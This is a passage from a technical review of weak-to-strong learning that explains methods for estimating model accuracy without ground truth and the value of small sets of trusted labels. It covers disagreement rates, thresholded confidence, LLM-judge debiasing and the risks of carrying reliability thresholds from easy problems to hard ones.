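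A larger misfit does not necessarily mean a better student. Suppose teacher A has an error of 0.10 and a misfit of 0.04, and teacher B has an error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.15. Teacher B's student improves more on its teacher, but its error could be as high as 0.15, compared with 0.06 for teacher A's student. Charikar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the teacher with the smallest difference between its error and its misfit, which again requires some ground truth to measure the teacher's error.

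### Training the same model twice

A developer can also compare a model with a second model trained the same way. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the examples. They counted how often the two classifiers disagreed on new, unlabeled images. Two classifiers that each have a 10% error rate could disagree on between 0% and 20% of images. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate.

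This held on three standard image datasets, even when the classifiers had so little training data that they were wrong about half the time. The disagreement rate was usually a little lower than the actual error rate, which was up to about 1.3 times as high. When Jiang and colleagues tested classifiers on a different style of image, such as cartoons instead of photos, the match was still fairly good for many combinations of styles. Among pretrained classifiers, the exceptions were those trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photos.

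Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Imagine training the model many times and looking at all the yes/no items on which 70% of the copies answer "yes." If the group of copies is calibrated, "yes" is correct for 70% of these items. A randomly chosen copy is then wrong with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

because it either answers "yes" when the truth is "no" or the reverse. Two randomly chosen copies disagree with the same probability, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If this calibration holds at every level, the expected disagreement rate equals the expected error rate.

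Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this reasoning is circular. The disagreement rate matches the error rate if the copies are calibrated on the new data, but checking that calibration requires labels for the new data. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also found that groups of copies are less well calibrated where they disagree more, even on data similar to their training data, which makes the estimate least reliable where it would be most useful.

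They also show that the argument works without a second copy. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the group's own probabilities predict, and a single model's probabilities also predict an error rate. In one of their examples, A is the correct answer 70% of the time, but a model gives A a probability of only 0.2. If the model samples its answers from its own probabilities, they predict an accuracy of 68%, while its actual accuracy is 38%.

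In weak-to-strong learning, two students trained on the same weak labels can also learn the same bias, such as a bias toward long answers, and then agree on the resulting errors. At best, their rate of disagreement would estimate how often a student's prediction differs from a new weak label, which a developer can already measure directly.

### Transferring a confidence threshold

If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Models are often badly calibrated on unfamiliar data, so Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use confidence in a different way. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, needs ground truth for one dataset but not for the dataset of interest:

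1. Measure the model's accuracy on the labeled dataset. Suppose it is 80%.
2. Find the confidence level that 80% of those examples exceed. Suppose it is 0.65.
3. Count the share of unlabeled examples in the new dataset that exceed 0.65. If it is 72%, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

For this to work, the model's confidence only has to drop in step with its accuracy from one dataset to the next, even if the two don't match.

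The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of three estimates made after Garg and colleagues calibrated the models on the labeled data. In the last four rows, the new images show either the same types of thing as the training data or new types within the same class, such as new breeds in a class of dogs.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement between two copies | Thresholded confidence |
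|---|---|---|---|
| Small images (CIFAR-10), newly collected | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Large images (ImageNet), naturally occurring changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same types | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new types | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving things, same types | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving things, new types | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

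Thresholded confidence gave the best estimate in every row, but all three methods did much worse on new types of input. With an estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points, a developer can't distinguish a teacher with 70% accuracy from a strong model with 80%. Weak-to-strong learning may be closer to these difficult cases, because the developer would set the threshold on questions people can answer and apply it to questions they can't.

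The method can also overestimate accuracy. Garg and colleagues analyze a simple classifier that relies partly on a misleading feature. They show that the method gives the classifier's exact accuracy when that feature becomes more or less common, but overestimates it when the useful feature becomes weaker on the new data.

### Why no estimate works everywhere

Garg and colleagues prove that such failures are unavoidable. Even with unlimited labeled data from one setting and unlimited unlabeled data from another, a developer who makes no further assumptions can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting only if the available information also determines how likely each label is for every input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

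An invented example shows how the same unlabeled data can fit two different accuracies. In the labeled dataset, half the items are "yes." A certain phrase appears in 90% of the "yes" items and 30% of the "no" items, or 60% of all items. A classifier answers "yes" whenever it sees the phrase, and is right 80% of the time. In the new dataset, the phrase appears in 84% of items. There are at least two possible reasons:

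- **The phrase has become more common, but its meaning is the same.** As before, 75% of items with the phrase are "yes," and 87.5% of items without it are "no." The classifier's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.
- **More items are "yes," but each class looks the same.** The share of "yes" items must have risen to 90% to explain the change. The classifier's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

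The new items look identical in both cases, so any method that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other. A developer who knows which kind of change has occurred can calculate the accuracy exactly, but that knowledge has to come from outside the unlabeled data.

### Guarantees for individual answers

A developer might ask for a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one 90% of the time, for example, instead of an estimate of accuracy. Conformal prediction can provide this guarantee for any kind of data, as long as ground truth is available for some examples and new examples come from the same source. The set gets larger when the model's confidence is low.

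In *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2022) asked whether weak labels could replace the ground truth. Each of their weak labels is a set of candidates that always includes the correct answer, such as five possible breeds for a photo of a dog. They prove that if a method guarantees, for every possible distribution, that its prediction sets contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, those sets must include each candidate with an average probability of at least 90%. If every weak label has at least five candidates, the prediction sets must therefore contain at least 4.5 answers on average, which does little to narrow down the correct one.

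The weak labels could be the same whichever candidate was correct. If the method often left out one of the five breeds, the guarantee would fail in the case where that breed was always correct, which the data can't rule out.

Weak-to-strong learning makes the problem harder because the weak labels can be wrong. On a yes/no task where the weak labels' error rate is unknown, a weak label of "yes" doesn't exclude "no," so both answers remain candidates. By the same argument, a 90% guarantee of including the correct answer would require sets that contain, on average, at least 1.8 of the two possible answers. Including each answer at random 90% of the time would meet that requirement without using the data.

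Cauchois and colleagues pursue a weaker goal, a set that contains at least one answer compatible with the weak label. This can be useful when any compatible answer will do. With a fallible teacher, though, the equivalent guarantee would be about what the teacher would say.

Missing ground truth also makes it hard to compare learning methods. In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), Wang, Niu and Sugiyama review research on learning from sets of candidate labels. They found that researchers had no principled way to choose a method's settings and tested their methods inconsistently. As a result, simple older algorithms had compared less well with complex new ones than they should have. Wang and colleagues propose selection criteria that don't need ordinary labels, but research in this field assumes that the correct answer is always among the candidates, and a weak model may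 leave it out.

### Errors that remain with unlimited data

A learning method is consistent if its result converges on the correct answer as the amount of data grows. Two papers from overlapping groups of researchers reach different conclusions about whether weak-to-strong methods can be consistent.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a mixture of hidden "concepts," such as personas. In its main example, a strong model is taught to answer questions like a pirate. The weak teacher has the right persona but gets facts wrong. For example, it names John Wayne as the star of a film in which Paul Newman played the lead. Training on these answers teaches the strong model the errors along with the style.

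Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues propose refinement as an alternative to training on weak labels. The developer puts some of the weak teacher's answers in a prompt, asks the strong model to answer a new question in the same way, and then trains the strong model on its own answers. The strong model picks up the persona from the examples but uses its own knowledge of the facts. They prove that refinement overcomes the limits of training on weak labels, assuming that the concepts don't overlap and that the teacher's errors never resemble a wrong concept.

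*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), by Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, studies a more general version of the problem and finds that training on weak labels and refinement are both inconsistent. Training on weak labels combines the teacher's bias with that of the original strong model, and these biases generally don't cancel. Refinement fails because the strong model lacks exact information about the teacher's bias, so it leaves some weight on wrong concepts when it infers the right one from the examples. If 10% of the refined answers come from a wrong concept, training on more refined answers only teaches the student that 90/10 mixture more precisely.

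An inconsistent method can still be useful. On grade-school math, refinement did better than training on weak labels but worse than training on answers from a more capable model.

They also describe a procedure that is consistent in theory. It separates the strong model's answers into concepts, does the same with the teacher's answers, and matches the two sets. It then keeps the strong model's version of each concept and takes the proportions from the teacher. The concepts must be distinguishable, and each of the teacher's concepts must be closer to its own counterpart than to any other. Without the second condition, the procedure could assign the right proportions to the wrong concepts. A similar problem arises with independent sources, which can be used to recover the classes but not their names.

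The researchers call the procedure idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They tested a simple version by sorting a strong model's answers into clusters and training GPT-4o-mini on the cluster most similar to the weak labels. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas training on the weak labels had reduced its accuracy and refinement had transferred the persona only partly. However, personas differ visibly in style, and correct solutions to a math problem may not cluster separately from plausible wrong ones.

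## What a small set of trusted labels adds

With trusted labels, a developer can tell whether two sources that agree are both right or both making the same mistake, which unlabeled data can't show. A trusted label is an answer that someone, such as an expert with plenty of time, has checked carefully enough to treat as ground truth. These labels are expensive, so a developer might have a hundred of them for a task with many thousands of weak labels. Weak-to-strong experiments usually rely on far more ground truth than that, often in places that are easy to overlook.

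### Where the experiments already use ground truth

The auxiliary confidence loss needs no ground truth to run, but Burns and colleagues used ground truth to develop it, scoring their methods many times as they worked and tuning them on eight labeled datasets. Testing on other datasets guards against overtuning, but it doesn't help a developer whose task is unlike any of the labeled ones.

They also needed true labels to balance the datasets. When one answer made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples with that answer until both answers were equally common, as the confidence loss assumes.

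Choosing the right method may matter more than choosing any setting. Training a chain of gradually larger models worked best on chess puzzles, but in preliminary tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward models. A developer without ground-truth labels would not have known which tasks it suited. EleutherAI also saw large differences between datasets and concluded that developers need a validation signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

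A fixed setting avoids tuning but isn't guaranteed to suit a new task. Lang and colleagues, for example, used a P(IK) threshold of 0.8 in all their experiments.

Ground-truth labels also help decide when to stop training. A student that starts copying its teacher's errors keeps improving on weak validation labels even as its true accuracy falls. On language tasks, stopping when ground-truth accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 0.10 compared with stopping on weak labels, and by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. On reward models, the gain was around 0.05. Burns and colleagues call stopping on ground truth cheating and don't count it as a valid method. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the highest of many noisy test scores is partly due to luck.

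### Checking only the disagreements

The cheapest way to compare two sources is to check only examples on which they differ. Examples on which they agree don't affect which source is more accurate. On a yes/no task, the difference is

strong accuracy − weak accuracy = D × (2r − 1)

where D is the share of examples on which the sources disagree and r is the share of those on which the strong source is right. The developer can count D without ground truth, so the trusted labels only have to estimate r.

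In the example of a thousand yes/no items, D is 26% and r is 180/260, or 69%, which gives a difference of 10 points. Suppose a developer has a large pool of items in the same proportions, checks 100 random disagreements, and finds that the strong model is right on 69. The 95% range for r is then about 60% to 78%, which puts the strong model between 5 and 15 points ahead. Checking 100 random items from the whole pool would give a wider range, about 0 to 20 points, because only about 26 of them would be disagreements. The developer would have to check about 430 items from the whole pool to match the precision of checking 100 disagreements.

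With three or more classes, both sources can be wrong when they disagree. The difference in accuracy is then D times the gap between the share of disagreements that the strong source gets right and the share that the weak source gets right.

A developer can test a selection rule the same way, by checking a random sample of the disagreements where the rule switches from the strong prediction to the weak label. If two thirds of the sampled switches are good, about 31 checks are enough for the 95% range to lie above one half, the break-even point.

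A small set of trusted labels can also be enough to decide when to stop training based on ground truth. Suppose two checkpoints (copies of the student saved at different times) disagree on 10% of new items, and the earlier one is 2 points more accurate. The earlier checkpoint is right on 60% of the disagreements, so checking roughly 90 of them would typically establish that it is better. Checking items at random would take about 960 checks.

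### Errors that both sources share

An audit of disagreements doesn't measure how accurate either source is overall. In the example, r would be 69% whether the sources were right in all 740 cases where they agreed or in none of them.

Measuring shared errors requires a random sample of agreements as well. Both sources are wrong on 120 of the 740 agreements, or 16%. Checking 100 agreements from the large pool would put this share between about 9% and 23%. Shared errors would then make up 7% to 17% of all items, which would limit any rule for choosing between the two labels to a maximum accuracy somewhere between 83% and 93%. The developer can use that range to judge how much a better selection rule could achieve.

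Together, the two samples give the strong model's accuracy:

0.74 × 0.84 + 0.26 × 0.69 = 80%

The margin of error is about 6 points. A simple random sample of 200 items would give about the same margin, so focusing on disagreements saves labels when choosing between sources, but not when measuring one of them.

### Correcting many judgments with a few labels

Developers often have one language model judge another's answers because human grading is slow and costly. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most such systems either treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts. A small trusted sample allows a more principled correction.

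One approach is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes this family of methods as combining a limited number of clean labels with many imperfect ones. To estimate a source's accuracy, give each answer a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then calculate

estimate = average true score on the trusted items + w × (average judged score on all items − average judged score on the trusted items)

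The weight w sets how much the judge counts. At w = 0 the judge has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula takes the judge's overall average and subtracts the bias measured on the trusted items.

Suppose the strong model judges the weak labels in the thousand-item example by accepting each one that matches its own answer. It accepts 74%, although only 70% are right. If the acceptance rate on the trusted items is also 4 points higher than the share of labels that are right, the estimate at w = 1 is 74% − 4% = 70%. Subtracting the excess measured on the trusted items removes the bias on average, however bad the judge is, as long as those items are a random sample of the whole.

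A better judge makes the estimate more precise. With the best weight and a very large number of judged items, the share of trusted labels still needed is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between judged and true scores. Here ρ² is about 0.26, so using the strong model's judgments reduces the number of trusted labels needed by about a quarter.

If the weak teacher judges the strong model instead, ρ² is only about 0.03, and the saving is about 3%. For the same precision, a weight of 1 would then require almost twice as many trusted labels as ignoring the teacher.

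Another correction uses the judge's error rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy is

(share accepted − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The strong model accepts 620 of the 700 correct weak labels (89%) and 120 of the 300 wrong ones (40%). Correcting its overall acceptance rate of 74% for these two rates again gives 70% as the share of weak labels that are correct. *Noisy but Valid* estimates the two rates on a small trusted sample and uses them in a statistical test that limits the chance of a false positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses the rates to estimate accuracy, and includes a version for judges whose reliability varies by type of output.

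Measuring the error rates on another dataset, where labels are easier to get, can give a wrong estimate of the weak teacher's accuracy. If the strong model accepted only 20% of wrong labels on that dataset, the formula would give an accuracy of 79% instead of 70%.

### The limit on what a weaker judge can save

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, debiasing its judgments can at most halve the number of ground-truth labels needed.

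A yes/no task shows why. The judge decides whether an answer is right by comparing it with its own answer, so its verdict is right exactly when its own answer is right. Suppose the judge and the model both have accuracy *a*. The most helpful judge would catch every error the model makes. It still has to make as many errors as the model does, so it also rejects an equal number of correct answers, and half of its rejections are false alarms. The correlation in this best case implies that the share of trusted labels still needed is

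1 / (2*a*)

This is 62.5% for a model with 80% accuracy and 56% for one with 90%. It approaches one half only as the model's accuracy nears 100%. A less accurate judge, or one with a different pattern of errors, saves less.

This calculation assumes that the trusted items are a random sample, that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the judge is better than chance. (A judge that was always wrong would be perfectly informative, since its verdicts could be reversed.) It also assumes that the judge gives only a verdict. The saving could be larger if the judge also reported its confidence and this showed where it was especially reliable.

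This limit usually applies in weak-to-strong learning, where the teacher is less accurate than the strong model. The teacher can do little to help audit the strong model, although the strong model can help audit the teacher. In the thousand-item example, the limit means that using the teacher could reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most 37.5%, and the actual reduction is about 3%.

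### Learning which labels to trust

Trusted labels can also be used to train a predictor of reliability, such as P(IK) or a trust function, but this takes more labels. On chess puzzles, *Trust Functions* reports an AUC of 0.76 with 100 labeled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

A thousand labels may still be more useful for this purpose than for training the student. Qwen3-4B solved only 1.6% of test puzzles after training on 1,000 true solutions, compared with 28.4% after 10,000. However, the untrained model often failed to produce a valid move, so it also had to learn the answer format. The weak teacher had also trained on 10,000 labeled puzzles before it could produce usable labels.

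Labels from another dataset are cheaper and can work better if the type of question is the same. Trust functions trained on each of five multiple-choice datasets had an average AUC of 0.82 on new questions from the same dataset, compared with 0.92 for the one trained on MMLU. MMLU supplied about 100,000 examples, while most of the others supplied 1,000 to 10,000. Possible overlap in questions makes the comparison uncertain. The advantage depends on keeping the same format, since the trust function trained on chess was almost useless for multiple choice.

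P(IK) also transferred worst when both format and difficulty changed, from science questions to grade-school math. On Winogrande, where the questions were also hard for the model but had only two answer choices, the loss in AUC was only about half as large. Scores on both datasets were fairly low even after training on the target dataset, so part of the difficulty is that the model's errors on hard questions are hard to predict even without transfer.

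### Setting a threshold

A reliability score still needs a cutoff. *Trust Functions* tests a way to choose one with 3,000 trusted labels from the target task, again on chess. The aim is to keep as many weak labels as possible while no more than 10% of them are wrong. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the labels above it and adds a safety margin:

upper limit = observed error rate + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

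Here n is the number of trusted examples above the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit. The researchers set both δ and the limit at 10%. The chosen threshold kept about 16% of the labels, or about 474 of the 3,000. The margin for 474 examples is 4.9 points, so the observed error rate was at most 5.1%. On other puzzles, the error rate stayed below 10%.

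The formal guarantee applies only to a threshold chosen in advance, because some of the 3,000 candidates will look good by luck. Dividing δ by 3,000 corrects for this, but it raises the margin for 474 examples to 10.4 points, so the threshold would fail even if it let through no errors. After the correction, the lowest upper limit for any threshold was about 15%, and none qualified.

The researchers suggest testing only about 100 thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one half of the labels and checking it on the other half. With 100 candidates, the margin for 474 examples would still be 8.5 points. An exact calculation from the counts of right and wrong labels is less conservative, and would give an upper limit of about 9% for 24 errors in 474 labels, even after correcting for 100 candidates. A few hundred labels above the cutoff can therefore support a useful guarantee if the developer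 considers few thresholds.

### From easy examples to hard ones

Trusted labels are usually available for examples that people can already answer. A developer would then choose a threshold using easy examples and apply it to hard ones. This is justified only if a weak label with a given score is as likely to be right on a hard example as on an easy one.

Data from *Trust Functions* show how badly this can fail. The researchers trained trust functions on MATH and applied them to Omni-MATH, a harder collection with difficulty ratings. The table shows which weak labels the filter kept for two Qwen3 teachers, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The accuracy figures combine the verdicts of an automatic answer checker and a grading model that reviewed the answers the checker rejected.

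| Difficulty | Problems | Kept, 1.7B teacher | Correct | Kept, 8B teacher | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% | 261 | 85% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% | 146 | 73% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% | 44 | 70% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% | 57 | 42% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% | 53 | 45% |

The filter kept few labels for the hardest problems, and most of those were wrong, even though their scores had passed the same cutoff as labels for easier problems. The smaller teacher's AUC of 0.83 on the whole collection does not show this.

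Bad labels did little visible harm to the student in this case. Qwen3-8B solved 26.6% of problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, after training on the smaller teacher's filtered labels. It solved 26.0% with randomly chosen weak labels and 27.4% with ground truth. But earlier research found that Qwen models can improve at math even when the training rewards are spurious, so bad labels may harm other models more.

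A developer might justify carrying a threshold over by testing it in steps, setting it on the easiest examples and checking it on the next level. The table shows that this test can miss a sharp drop in accuracy at a harder level. A developer with trusted labels for the first three levels would have seen a gradual decline and might have expected about 60% accuracy at the fourth. The actual figures were 19% and 42%. Similarly, the students that Burns and colleagues trained on easy chess puzzles often improved on somewhat harder puzzles but not on the hardest.

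Testing in steps also requires a measure of difficulty that works without ground truth. Burns and colleagues compared GPT-4's difficulty ratings with a weak model's confidence and, where available, human ratings. The measures matched fairly well on math but not on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

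The most direct way to justify the threshold is to check a random sample of the hard labels that pass it. If 29 checks find no errors, the error rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. Far fewer checks are needed to discover a serious failure. With the smaller Qwen teacher, about four in five of the labels kept at the two hardest levels were wrong, so three checks would almost certainly have found an error. If nobody can check even a few hard answers, the case for the threshold depends entirely on the trend among easier ones.
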